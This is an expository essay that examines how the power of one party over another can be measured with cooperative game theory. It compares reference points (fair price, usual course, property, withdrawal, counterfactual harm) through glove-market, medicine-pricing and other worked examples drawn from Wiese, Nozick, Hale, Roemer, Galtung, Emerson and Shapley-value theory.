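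Wiese's definition also allows a "normal" situation as the reference point, and if "normal" means "usual", an observer can find p from records. But if the seller has charged 4/5 every week for years, then 4/5 is the usual price, and by this standard he has no power. The standard can detect a monopolist's power when he has just raised the price, but not once the high price has become usual.

### A couple with unequal prospects

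Wiese applies the same definition to a man and a woman who both like living together, where the man would do better alone than the woman would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that living together is worth 10 in total, and that alone he would have 4 and she would have 2. He adds 4 if he joins first and 10 − 2 = 8 if he joins second, so his Shapley value is the average of the two, 6. She adds 2 or 10 − 4 = 6, so hers is 4. Wiese takes an equal split as the norm, which here means 5 each. The man gets 1 more than the norm and the woman gets 1 less, so he has power over her.

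In general, if v(M) is what the man would have alone and v(W) is what the woman would have alone, then

D(M) = ½ [v(M) − v(W)] and D(W) = ½ [v(W) − v(M)].

The value of living together cancels out. Suppose the gap between the two partners' prospects if they lived alone is the same in two couples. The man then has the same power over his partner in a very happy couple as in one that barely prefers living together to living alone.

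There is a small but important change here from the glove example. In that example Wiese splits the gain from trading, whereas here he splits everything the couple has. With gloves this makes no difference, because a single glove is worth nothing. For the couple it does. They would have 4 + 2 = 6 if they lived apart, and they have 10 together, so living together gains them 4. If each should get half of this gain on top of what he or she would have alone, the fair outcome is 6 for him and 4 for her. That is what they actually get, so the power disappears. The same would happen with any other numbers, since the Shapley value for two people always splits the gain equally. Another possible norm is to share the 10 in proportion to what each would have alone. He should then get 10 × 4/6, or about 6.7. He gets only 6, so by this norm she has power over him. (These two norms are not in Wiese's example.)

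A supporter of the egalitarian norm will probably object that the other two norms treat the woman's poor prospects as her own responsibility. Suppose she would have 4 alone if employers in the town hired women, but has 2 because they do not. With 4, she would have been the man's equal, and each of them would have got 5. By the egalitarian norm, the employers' refusal gives him a power of 1 over her. If the norm is to split the gain, her fair share falls from 5 to 4 along with her actual share, so he has no power over her. A supporter of splitting the gain can reply that the man is no more to blame for the employers than she is, and that he should not have to give up what he could have had without her. The two supporters can agree on every number in the coalition function and still disagree about whether her 2 is a just starting point.

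The coalition function also gives the couple a single number to divide. This assumes that his payoff and hers are in the same units and that either can transfer part of their payoff to the other. These assumptions are harmless when people trade gloves for money, but in a marriage, Baldwin's doubts about comparing different people's payoffs fully apply. An observer who calls 5 and 5 an equal split must already have a view about when two people are doing equally well.

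### A standard of fairness taken from the players

In these examples the observer chooses the norm, but it could also come from the people being studied. *The Power of a Coalition* (Maschler, 1963) defines a measure of the power of each group of players that requires information about what Maschler calls their "psychology", which includes their bargaining abilities, their moral codes, their roles in the various groups and their prior expectations. He calls this information the players' standard of fairness, and discusses how to determine it by experiment and from theory.

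Maschler suggests that his measure may describe a game better than the coalition function does. The game with one left and two right gloves shows why it might, although the numbers here are invented. Player 1 is worth 0 alone, and players 2 and 3 are worth 0 together, yet all three can obtain 1. Suppose players 2 and 3 agree to bargain with player 1 as a bloc. The coalition function gives 0 for both sides, which does little to predict how they will divide the 1. If all three players think that two sides who need each other should split equally, each side might have a power of 1/2. If they think that every person should count equally, player 1 might have 1/3 and the bloc 2/3. In both cases the two figures add up to 1. Maschler's measure turns every game into what he calls a constant-sum game, in which the power of a group and the power of everyone outside it always add up to the same total.

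This is more neutral, since observers with different politics can agree on what these players think is fair. However, Maschler uses the standard of fairness to calculate how much a group can claim, whereas Wiese uses a norm to judge what people got. The players' standard would not be easy to transfer to Wiese's definition.

One difficulty is that the players may disagree about what is fair. The seller of the left glove may think that any price a buyer will pay is fair, while the buyer thinks that the fair price is 1/2. Even outsiders do not always favour equal shares. In de Clippel and Rozen's *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, people with no stake divided money among three others, and their choices depended on what smaller groups of the three could have obtained. This is some evidence that people adjust their idea of fairness to the coalition function, but a seller and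 a buyer might not adjust it in the same way.

The other difficulty is the one Lukes raised about preferences. If power can shape what people want, it can presumably shape what they think they deserve. Suppose the woman in Wiese's couple has come to believe, as her partner does, that her proper share is 3 out of 10, but she gets 4. By the couple's own standard, she is 1 better off than she should be and he is 1 worse off, so she has power over him.

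### Whether it is enough to declare the norm

Wiese writes in the textbook that he has not solved the problem of which norm to use as the reference point. Instead, he offers a "taxonomy" that shows the difference obtained with each norm. He grants that this may look evasive, but argues that no choice of reference point is unambiguous, so an analyst can only declare the norm and calculate.

Declaring the norm has considerable advantages. A socialist and a libertarian can both accept that if 1/2 is the fair price of the glove, the seller has gained 3/10. It also separates their disagreement about fairness from disagreements that evidence could settle. For example, solution concepts differ on what the left-glove holder gets when there are two right gloves. The Shapley value gives him 2/3. A rule by Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze gives him 1/2 once he has paired up with a buyer, because it ignores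 the other right glove. A rule by André Casajus gives him 3/4, and the core gives him 1. Against a fair price of 1/2, his gain is 1/6, 0, 1/4 or 1/2 respectively. These are rival predictions, which an observer can test by checking what the glove sells for.

Observers with different norms can sometimes agree about changes, too. Suppose five more people with right gloves arrive, so that nine people want the one left glove. Player 1 now comes first in only a tenth of the orders, and his payoff rises from 4/5 to 9/10. If the fair price is 1/2, his difference rises from 3/10 to 4/10. If the competitive price is the fair one, his difference rises from −1/5 to −1/10. Both observers record an increase of 1/10 because a fair price that stays the same cancels out of the comparison. It does not cancel out if the norm depends on the number of people. If everyone should share equally, a fair share falls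 from 1/5 to 1/10, and Player 1's difference rises by 1/5. Even when the observers agree, they agree only that the price has gone up, which they could have established without a definition of power.

The taxonomy doesn't settle who has power over whom, which is what most people would want to learn from it. The socialist and the libertarian accept each other's arithmetic, but each will put in a different fair price, so they may get opposite answers. Neither can use the answer to argue about fairness, because it already depends on what they consider fair. If someone tells B that the price for the gutters was unfair because A had power over her in this sense, they are only repeating that the price was unfair.

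Wiese describes the reference situation in factual terms, as what the players would get if player 2 were not subject to player 1's power, so a defender might say that the norm stands in for something factual. But Wiese gives no reason to think that the left glove would sell for 1/2 in that situation. To find out the price, an observer would have to remove only the seller's power, and so would already need to know what that power consists of. Taking away the seller's glove would leave nothing to sell. Giving left gloves to three other people would make the two kinds equally scarce, and the Shapley value would then be 1/2 for everyone, but it would also change the number of pairs to share.

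An analyst who wanted to avoid judging what is fair could publish the actual payoffs and let readers subtract whatever they think is fair. Readers would lose no information, and the figures would be neutral between their norms. However, the figures would be prices and shares rather than amounts of power.

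## Choosing a reference point: coercion, exploitation and harm

An observer can compare an actual price with something other than a fair price. People who study coercion, exploitation and harm have compared what happened with what usually happens, what the law entitles people to, what people could have if they left, and what was possible at the time. Some of these comparisons look more factual than an appeal to fairness.

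The choice of reference point can determine whether we find any power at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one person sells a certain medicine. A dose costs her 10 to make and is worth 500 to a buyer, and she charges him 300. The buyer's payoff is 500 − 300 = 200, and the seller's is 300 − 10 = 290. The table compares these payoffs with those in three other situations: a sale at 20, the usual price until the other makers closed; a sale at the price that splits the gain of 490 equally; and no sale.

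| Reference point | Price | Buyer's difference | Seller's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual price | 20 | −280 | +280 |
| Equal split of the gain | 255 | −45 | +45 |
| No sale | none | +200 | +290 |

Compared with the usual price or the equal split, the seller is better off and the buyer is worse off, so by Wiese's definition the seller has power over the buyer. Compared with no sale, both are better off, so neither has power over the other. A socialist and a libertarian can agree on all these figures, but a neutral measure would also need a reference point that both would choose.

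### What usually happens and what ought to happen

When the seller tells the buyer that he will get the medicine only if he pays 300, she could be threatening to withhold it or offering to supply it. Most later writers on this difference respond to the philosopher Robert Nozick's paper "Coercion" (1969). Çakır explains that Nozick starts from the concept of a proposal, which covers both threats and offers. According to E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?*, Nozick's conditions for coercion include that one person threatens another, that the threat makes some action substantially less attractive, and that the first person makes the threat for that purpose. Because his account requires a threat, Nozick needs a way to recognise one.

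The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) summarises his answer: a proposal is a threat if it makes an action turn out worse for the other person than it would in the normal and expected course of events. If the buyer could normally count on getting the medicine for 20, refusing to pay 300 would normally leave him with a payoff of 480 but now leaves him with nothing, so the seller has threatened him. If he normally had no access to the medicine, refusing leaves him where he was, so she has made him an offer.

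The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is too unstable to serve as the reference point. A merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they were, but Frankfurt thinks he is only making them a poorer offer. He suggested comparing the proposal with what would happen if the person making it were absent, which in the medicine example means no sale.

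Nozick saw a different difficulty, which is that "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. He imagined an owner who beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since the owner should not beat him at all. Nozick concluded that it is a threat. When the usual course and the moral course differ, he uses the one that the person receiving the proposal prefers, and the slave would rather not be beaten.

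Under this rule, some moral disagreements barely affect the measured loss. Suppose the usual price of the medicine is 20 and the seller now demands 300. A socialist thinks she ought to charge what the medicine costs her, 10, while a libertarian thinks she has no duty to sell it to anyone. For the socialist, the moral course is a sale at 10, which the buyer prefers to a sale at 20, so he has lost 290. For the libertarian, the moral course may include no sale, and the buyer prefers the usual price to that, so he has lost 280. Both find a threat, and they nearly agree on its size. But if the seller has always charged 300, the socialist still finds a loss of 290, while the libertarian finds none. So the two nearly agree only when the usual price is good for the buyer.

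Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) relies on the moral course alone. For Wertheimer, a proposal is a threat if it would leave someone worse off than they have a right to be. Suppose A finds B drowning and says he will pull him out for ten thousand dollars. This is a threat if A has a duty to rescue B anyway, and an offer if he doesn't. Two people who agree on how deep the water is, how well A swims and how much money B has can still classify the proposal differently if they disagree about whether A has that duty.

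Agreeing to use a moral reference point doesn't settle which one to use, either. *Coercive Wage Offers* notes that Nozick sets it entirely by people's prior rights, while some other defenders of a moral account would consider what produces the most benefit overall. If the seller owns her stock, she has the right to refuse a sale. But the total benefit rises whenever someone who values a dose at more than 10 gets one, which is an argument for a price close to 10.

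The disagreement is easy to overlook because the standard example is a robbery, where every plausible reference point gives the same verdict and nobody has to choose one. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* observes that most work since Nozick explains coercion by how the victim's situation changes from a baseline, such as the passer-by's situation before the gunman approaches. The robbery counts as coercion whether the baseline is what usually happens, what the law allows or what almost everyone thinks should happen, because in all three the passer-by keeps his wallet.

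### The coercion in property law

Long before Nozick, the American lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued against building morality into the concept of coercion. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923), he criticised the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to stop people from compelling one another but otherwise mostly leave the economy alone.

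Hale imagines a driver who demands a thousand dollars from a pedestrian in return for taking care to stop his car when they meet on the road. Most people would call this a threat, although the driver is asking to be paid for doing something helpful. Hale thinks this is because the driver already has a legal and moral duty to stop, but he argues that neither duty can serve to define coercion. If coercion means demanding payment for not breaking a legal duty, then by definition no legal system could permit private coercion. If it means demanding payment for not breaking a moral duty, then anyone who calls pressure coercive has already judged it wrong, and condemning it for being coercive is circular. Hale therefore prefers to use the word coercion "in a sense which involves no moral judgment".

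In this sense, somebody who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is coerced. The law forbids him to eat those peanuts without the owner's consent, and he pays to have the prohibition lifted. The coercion hardly matters with peanuts, but Hale applies the same reasoning to wages. No law forbids eating in general, but property law forbids a person who owns nothing to eat any food, farm any land or use any machine without its owner's consent. If he can't get money without working for an employer, the law makes him choose between obeying some employer and starving.

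Workers and customers can also exert pressure, by withholding their labour and their money. An employer who pays high wages because his workers might otherwise leave is submitting to their will. Hale concludes that "income is the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons", and he means everybody's income. He adds that transferring control of a factory from its owner to public officials or a union would only shift the constraint to other people, without changing its amount. By his definition, Carver's system is as coercive as communism. This conclusion suits neither side, which is some evidence that his concept is neutral.

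It also creates a difficulty for anyone who takes existing property as the reference point. This choice has the advantage that ownership is a matter of record. The seller owns the medicine, the buyer owns his money, and if they do not trade, each keeps what he or she has. By this standard the buyer gains 200 from the sale. But suppose we add to the example that other firms could make the medicine for 10 and only a patent prevents them. Without the patent, competition might bring the price down to about 10, and the buyer would gain about 490. Compared with the same property without the patent, he has therefore lost about 290.

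A socialist and a libertarian who search the patent register will find the same entry and can calculate the same figure. But they may not both regard it as a measure of the seller's power, since her power could consist largely of the patent. Some libertarians oppose patents, so the two might agree in this case, though probably not about land. In a slave society, the records list the slave as part of the owner's property.

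Hale's neutral concept shares a problem with Dahl's. If nearly every payment results from coercion on both sides, the buyer learns nothing from hearing that the seller coerced him. How bad the alternative is for each party could still distinguish the strong one from the weak one. Hale remarks that an employer's threat to withhold wages is effective in proportion to how hard it is to find another job, and that a worker's threat to leave is effective in proportion to the damage leaving would do.

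### Leaving with a share

Karl Marx and his followers usually defined exploitation by the labour that workers give and the labour contained in what they get back. In 1982 the economist John Roemer proposed a definition that asks how people would fare if they left. He restates it in *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation*. Divide a society into a group S and everyone else, S′. The group S is exploited, and S′ exploits it, if three conditions hold:

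1. S would be better off if it withdrew from society with an equal share per person of the productive assets that people can transfer to one another.
2. S′ would be worse off if it withdrew with its own equal share of those assets.
3. S′ would be worse off if S withdrew with only what S now owns.

(One printed version has "worse off" in the first condition, which Zwolinski and Wertheimer (2016), in *Notes to Exploitation*, identify as a misprint.) The third condition is that the exploiters benefit from the presence of the people they exploit.

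Roemer had workers and capitalists in mind, but his test can also be applied to the medicine example. Treat the buyer and the seller as the whole society, and suppose that the right to make the medicine is a transferable patent. If the buyer leaves with a share in the patent, he can make a dose for 10 and has 500 − 10 = 490 instead of 200. The seller loses her profit of 290 whether she leaves with her share or he leaves with only his own possessions. All three conditions hold, so she exploits him.

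Whether the buyer is exploited depends on what he may take with him if he leaves. If he takes only what he owns, he goes without the medicine and has 0 instead of 200, so by this standard he is not exploited. Now suppose there is no patent, and only the seller can make the medicine because she is an exceptionally skilled chemist. She cannot transfer her skill, so an equal share of transferable assets would give him some glassware but not the medicine. He would be better off leaving only if he could also take a share of her skill.

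Roemer names a type of exploitation for each of these rules. Exploitation is feudal when people would gain by leaving with what they already have. For example, a serf who farms his own strip of land but must also work for a lord would be better off leaving with what he has. Exploitation is capitalist when people would gain by leaving with an equal share of transferable assets, and socialist when they would gain only if they also took a share of skills. Levi (1982), in *Toward a property-rights theory of exploitation*, says this account traces exploitation to unequal property, skills and status rather than to the market or to the labour that goes into goods.

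Roemer's test has an advantage over comparison with a fair price, because an observer needs a view only about who should have which assets, and economics can then supply the payoffs. But people disagree about assets at least as much as they disagree about prices. A libertarian would presumably let people leave with whatever they had acquired legitimately, while an egalitarian would give them equal shares. An egalitarian who thinks that nobody deserves their talents would also count skills among the assets to be equalised. Roemer does not claim to avoid this disagreement. In *Should Marxists be Interested in Exploitation?* (Roemer, 1985), he describes exploitation as the distributional result of an unjust inequality in assets, and says that the central question is then when a distribution of assets is unjust. He later amended the definition in response to criticism, but he could not have made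 it neutral without giving up the idea that exploitation results from injustice.

### What people could have avoided

In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969), Galtung defines violence by comparing people's actual physical and mental condition with their potential condition, which depends on the knowledge and resources of the time. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was hardly violence, because it may have been unavoidable, but such a death today is violence, because the medical resources to prevent it exist. Similarly, he says that a life expectancy of thirty was not a sign of violence in the Neolithic period but would be one now.

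On this definition, violence can occur without anyone committing it. When one husband beats his wife, Galtung calls it personal violence. When a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance, he calls it structural violence, because it is built into the structure of society. His other examples include people starving when there is enough food, and a society in which the upper classes live twice as long as the lower classes.

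By Galtung's comparison, a buyer who pays 300 for the medicine and recovers has suffered no bodily violence, because he is as healthy as he could have been, although he paid fifteen times the usual price. If another patient cannot raise 300 and dies without a dose that costs 10 to make, his death was avoidable. A researcher using this comparison can therefore find a loss where there was no sale, which was not possible by comparing prices. But the researcher can't always tell who has power over whom. This is easy with one seller, but if poor people die young because of bad housing, bad schools and distant hospitals, a researcher can measure the years of life they lose without being able to identify anyone who caused the loss.

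Whether something was possible is partly a question of fact, but to calculate lost years of life, as Galtung and Høivik later did, a researcher also has to decide which resources were available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the people in a country live to 80 and the other half to 60, so the average is 70. If dividing the existing medical resources equally would let everyone live to 74, the average loss is 4 years. If also giving the army's budget to hospitals would raise that to 76, the loss is 6 years. Galtung includes resources that people use for other purposes, which favours the second figure, but a general who thinks the army prevents an invasion would say that its budget was never available.

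The researcher also has to decide which potentials count. Galtung calls this "highly problematic", especially for the mental side of life. He would count it as violence if fewer people can read than could have learned to, but not if fewer people are Christians than could have been, because nearly everyone values literacy and many people do not value Christianity. He admits that relying on consensus is not satisfactory. It would fail in his own case of the million husbands if they and their wives all agreed that wives have no need to read.

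Galtung's *Cultural Violence* (1990) describes how a culture can make violence look acceptable or prevent people from noticing it, which is a good reason not to rely on consensus. It defines violence as avoidable insults to basic needs. This definition probably reduces the disagreement, since few people deny that survival is a basic need. People with opposed values could agree on how many deaths a given budget would have prevented, but they would have more trouble agreeing on a list of needs that goes much beyond survival.

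### Default payoffs in definitions of harm

Computer scientists have run into the same choice while trying to define harm precisely enough for automated systems to take it into account. The most widely accepted philosophical account says that an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it. But "without it" can be vague, and Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, replace it with a default action that someone chooses for the case at hand. To judge a drug, the default might be a placebo, and to judge a negligent doctor, it might be standard clinical practice. The harm of an action is then

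harm = the expected value of max(0, payoff under the default action − actual payoff).

The maximum means that only losses count, so benefits to some people do not cancel out harm to others.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover by themselves, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are the same, but they say that doctors prefer Treatment 1, because Treatment 2 kills some people who would otherwise have lived. Their measure also ranks Treatment 1 as less harmful. With no treatment as the default, the harm of Treatment 1 is 0 and that of Treatment 2 is 0.1, since half of the 20% whom it kills would have recovered untreated.

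Changing the default changes who does harm. A doctor who gives her patients nothing harms nobody if the default is no treatment. If the default is Treatment 1, she harms 30% of them, because half would die untreated and Treatment 1 would have saved 60% of that half. (The 30% figure is not in the paper.) Whether she harmed her patients or merely failed to help them depends on what she was supposed to do.

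Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think measuring harm against a default action gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and her patient has a very rare allergic reaction, much worse than the original illness. Following the guidelines is the obvious default action, so the measured harm is zero, although she clearly harmed the patient. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern use a default payoff instead. An event harms a person if that person's payoff is below the default and the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

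Their examples show how much a judgement of harm depends on the default. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it would be odd to say that Batman harmed him, so the default should be Robin's payoff without clubs. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received a new set every season, the default should include the clubs, and then Batman does harm him. Beckers and colleagues also say that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The causes and payoffs can be the same in both countries, and only the default differs.

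In the medicine example, the seller could have charged less, so whether the sale at 300 counts as harmful depends entirely on the default. The sale is harmful if the default is the buyer's payoff at the usual price (480) or under an equal split (245), but harmless if the default is 0.

Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default. They say that reasonable people can disagree about it, as they do about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life, and they consider this flexibility a feature of the definition. The flexibility is useful if the purpose is to locate a disagreement. But observation can settle only some of the defaults in the examples. It can show whether restaurant customers usually tip, but not whether continued life is the right default for a patient who wants to die.

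People can also disagree about which alternatives to include. In another of their examples, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, hurting Bob, who is inside. The manufacturer considers only two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing, and doing nothing would have hurt Bob more. Bob adds a third option, alerting him, and claims he would then have avoided both obstacles. This dispute is at least partly factual, since tests might show how fast drivers like Bob react. But whether a manufacturer has to design a car that alerts him in time is again a question about what people owe each other.

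Most later work still leaves the default for the user to supply. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) adopts the definition with a default payoff and explains the default as the expected or "normal" payoff in the situation, which brings back Nozick's ambiguity. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures the harm of an AI system's decision against a baseline decision that somebody has to specify.

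In medicine the usual default is the current standard of care. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that it can lead doctors in a circle. They invent three ways of dealing with tuberculosis, whose outcomes have ranks from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects):

| Treatment | Outcomes and their ranks |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 of patients die (1), 5/6 keep a latent infection (4) |
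| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get a highly resistant infection (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get a less resistant infection (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) |

Suppose that doctors replace the current standard whenever a new treatment would benefit at least as many patients as it would harm. They start with no treatment. Strong antibiotics would leave at least half of the patients better off, so these become the standard. Weak antibiotics would leave at least half better off than strong ones, so the standard changes again. But at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. The doctors compared each new treatment with the current standard and followed their rule, yet they ended up with a treatment that is worse, by the same rule, than no treatment.

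Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average payoffs instead, which always produces a consistent order once each outcome has a number. People can then disagree about the numbers. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first, weak ones second and no treatment last. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed. Both scales preserve the ranking from death to full cure, and Sawant and Stensrud report that suitable numbers can produce any order of the three treatments.

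*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) defines harm for systems that learn to make a series of decisions, and its definition doesn't require choosing a default. It compares an action only with alternatives that do worse on average. The action harms a person if one of those alternatives would have been better for that person. Treatment 2 does better on average than no treatment, but it harms the 10% of patients who would have survived untreated. This is a sensible standard for a doctor who is trying to do the best for her patients as a group. It is less useful for studying power, because a powerful person may be trying to do the best for herself. For buyers, a sale at 300 is better than no sale and worse than a sale at 20. If the definition uses the buyers' payoffs, it compares the sale at 300 with no sale, finds no harm, and leaves out the 280 that the buyer could have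 saved.

### When abuse is normal

Of all these reference points, the statistically normal one seems the most neutral. The usual price of a medicine can be found from records, without any opinion about prices. Nozick's slave example is the obvious test. In a hypothetical society, a day without a beating is worth 10 to a slave and a day with one is worth 4. Since 95 of every 100 slaves are beaten each day, the normal payoff for a slave is 4.

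A master who beats his slave leaves him with the normal payoff of 4. The difference is 0, so the master has no power over the slave by Wiese's definition, and with a default of 4 he does not harm the slave by the definition of Beckers and colleagues. If the master skips the beating in return for extra work that lowers the slave's payoff by 3, the slave gets 10 − 3 = 7 and counts as having benefited. These figures are correct, and a slave-owner and an abolitionist would calculate them the same way. But the measure leaves out the master's ability to decide every morning whether the slave gets 4 or 10.

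Using the average instead of the most common payoff makes little difference. The average is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 = 4.3, so each beaten slave has a loss of 0.3. To get a large loss, an observer has to compare the slaves with other people. If there are four free people for every slave, and a free person's day is worth 20, then 20 is the most common payoff in the society, and a beaten slave is 16 below it.

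An abolitionist will find it natural to compare a slave with a free person. The slave-owner may reply that slaves should be compared with other slaves, just as an economist who wants to know whether an apprentice is badly paid looks at the pay of other apprentices. Both can calculate a normal payoff without error, but they disagree about whether a slave and a free person belong in the same class, which is very close to their disagreement about slavery itself. Galtung's example of the husbands raises the same problem. A wife who cannot read is normal among wives but unusual among adults, and someone who thinks wives should not be educated will want to compare her with other wives.

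An observer could avoid the argument by fixing the class in advance, for instance by always comparing people with others of the same legal status. The measure would then be neutral and could identify a master who is crueller than the rest, but it could not detect cruelty that all masters share. If every master began to beat his slave twice a day, and this lowered the value of a slave's day to 1, the normal payoff would also fall to 1, and the measured power of each master would still be 0.

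## What each side would lose if the other withdrew

An observer can ask how each party would fare if the other left, without deciding what is normal or fair. People make this comparison themselves when they ask, "Where would you be without me?" Wiese bases a definition of power on this comparison and takes the central idea from an older theory in sociology.

### Power as the other person's dependence

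Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to studies that rank the powerful people in a town as if power were a personal trait. The same person may dominate one neighbour and give way to another, so it means little to call him powerful without saying over whom. In Emerson's theory, A depends on B if B can help A get something that A wants. The dependence rises with how much A wants it and falls with how easily A could get it elsewhere. Emerson then equates each person's power with the other's dependence. If P(A,B) is A's power over B, and D(B,A) is B's dependence on A, then

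P(A,B) = D(B,A) and P(B,A) = D(A,B).

Power in this sense is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, even if A never asks for anything that B would resist.

Emerson illustrates this with two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and take turns choosing the game. Then a third child, C, moves in nearby and meets A but not B. A now depends less on B, while B depends on A as much as before. Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B, and that B will accept A's proposals more often, perhaps without any of the children understanding why.

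Emerson defines A's power advantage as P(A,B) − P(B,A), and he thinks that relations with such an advantage are unstable. B may lose interest in playing or find other friends. B may also flatter A, so that A cares more about B's company, or team up with C, so that A has to deal with them together. (Emerson sees the growth of trade unions as an example of this last move.) But people can also get used to giving in. In another of his examples, a girl with a strict upbringing badly wants to date, and the boy who sometimes takes her out makes sexual advances. If she loses interest in dating, his power over her shrinks. If she changes her moral views instead, his advances trouble her less, but she is still vulnerable to his next demand.

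Emerson thought that two people's power over each other remains even when it is equal. He contrasted two casual friends with Leopold and Loeb, two young men who committed a murder together. Power could be balanced in both pairs, but Leopold and Loeb could each have had profound control over the other.

Emerson did not say how to calculate dependence, because he thought only research could show exactly how wants and alternatives combine. Wiese suspects that another reason, which Emerson may not have noticed, was that a number would have required a reference point.

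### The withdrawal definition

Wiese uses withdrawal, one party's leaving the relationship, as the reference point. On this definition, person 1 has power over person 2 if 1 would lose less by 2's withdrawal than 2 would lose by 1's. An observer calculates

L₁ = 1's payoff with 2 present − 1's payoff with 2 absent

L₂ = 2's payoff with 1 present − 2's payoff with 1 absent

and finds that 1 has power over 2 when L₁ is smaller than L₂. The formula contains no fair or usual price.

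To apply this to the children, suppose that playing one's own favourite game is worth 3 and playing the other child's favourite is worth 0 (the numbers are invented). When A and B take turns, each gets 1.5 on average and would lose 1.5 if the other withdrew. After C arrives, A can spend an afternoon with C instead, which is worth 1. A would now lose only 0.5 if B withdrew, while B would still lose 1.5 if A did, so A has power over B. If A then insists on her favourite game two thirds of the time, a figure that Wiese also uses, she gets 2 on average and B gets 1. Each would lose 1 if the other withdrew, so power is balanced again.

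Emerson and Wiese interpret this change differently. Emerson thinks A is using her power advantage when she gets her way, and that balance returns only if something else happens, such as B losing interest under the pressure of A's demands. Wiese thinks A restores the balance just by getting her way, because the worse terms leave B with less to lose. He also doubts Emerson's claim that new alternatives tend to balance power, because each side wants more alternatives for itself and fewer for the other, whether or not power is already balanced. A firm whose customers already depend on it may still merge with its rivals, making those customers even more dependent.

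### One seller and four buyers again

In Wiese's glove game with one seller and four possible buyers, the Shapley value gives the seller 4/5 and each buyer 1/20. Every buyer needs the seller, who can apparently do without any one of them, so one would expect the seller to have power over each buyer.

If one buyer withdraws, three remain, and the seller's payoff falls to 3/4. If the seller withdraws, nobody can make a pair, and the buyer's payoff falls to 0. The losses are

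L(seller) = 4/5 − 3/4 = 1/20

L(buyer) = 1/20 − 0 = 1/20,

so power is balanced. Wiese calls this a "striking result" and bad news for his attempt to define power without an arbitrary reference point.

The two losses are equal because of the price. The seller loses little when one buyer leaves, because the other three still compete for the glove and the price falls only from 4/5 to 3/4. Left gloves are scarce, which makes the seller hard to replace but also lets him charge 4/5. Each buyer therefore also loses little when the seller leaves, since a buyer had only a one in four chance of getting the glove and would have kept only 1/5 after paying for it.

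The same happens with any number of buyers. With n buyers, the seller gets n/(n + 1) and each buyer gets 1/(n(n + 1)). If one buyer withdraws, the seller loses

n/(n + 1) − (n − 1)/n = 1/(n(n + 1)),

which is exactly what each buyer would lose without the seller. With a single buyer, both would lose 1/2. With 99 buyers, the seller and any one buyer would each lose 1/9900. By this measure, the seller's power over any one buyer shrinks as more buyers compete for his glove.

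The equality holds only before anyone knows who will get the glove. Suppose that chance has picked a buyer, and he is about to pay 4/5. If the seller now walks away, this buyer loses 1/5. If the buyer walks away, the seller can turn to the other three and get 3/4, so he loses only 1/20. At that moment the seller does have power over the buyer by Wiese's definition. (This calculation is not in Wiese's paper.)

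The balance also depends on the buyers leaving one at a time. If all four left together, the seller would lose 4/5, whereas the four would lose only 1/5 in total if he left. So they have good reason to bargain as a bloc, like the workers in Emerson's trade unions. The game then has two players who need each other, and the Shapley value gives each side 1/2, which it would lose if the other withdrew. Power is balanced again, but the price has fallen from 4/5 to 1/2.

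### Why power comes out balanced in every game

The economist Roger Myerson introduced this equality of losses in 1980, under the name of balanced contributions, as a general condition on how a group divides its gains. Let φᵢ(N) be what person i gets when everyone in the group N takes part, and let N∖j be the same group without person j. The condition is that for any two people i and j,

φᵢ(N) − φᵢ(N∖j) = φⱼ(N) − φⱼ(N∖i).

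The left side is what i would lose if j withdrew, and the right side is what j would lose if i withdrew. According to the theorem, the Shapley value is the only solution concept that meets this condition and divides the whole joint gain. Anyone who predicts payoffs with the Shapley value will therefore find balanced power between any two people in any game.

The proof for two people takes only a few lines. Let v(1) and v(2) be what they could obtain alone, and v(12) what they could obtain together. Someone who is alone gets all that he can obtain alone, so the two conditions are

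φ₁ + φ₂ = v(12)

φ₁ − v(1) = φ₂ − v(2).

Solving them gives φ₁ = ½ [v(12) + v(1) − v(2)]. This is the Shapley value, the average of what person 1 adds by joining first, v(1), and by joining second, v(12) − v(2).

Wiese derives the payoffs for three people from their threats to withdraw. Person 1 has a left glove, persons 2 and 3 have a right glove each, and their payoffs are x₁, x₂ and x₃. If person 1 withdrew, person 2 would have nothing, so she would lose x₂. If person 2 withdrew, person 1 would have only person 3 to trade with and would get 1/2, so he would lose x₁ − 1/2. If both threats carry the same weight, x₂ = x₁ − 1/2. The same argument with person 3 gives x₃ = x₁ − 1/2. The three payoffs add up to 1, so 3x₁ − 1 = 1. Person 1 therefore gets 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each, which are the Shapley payoffs.

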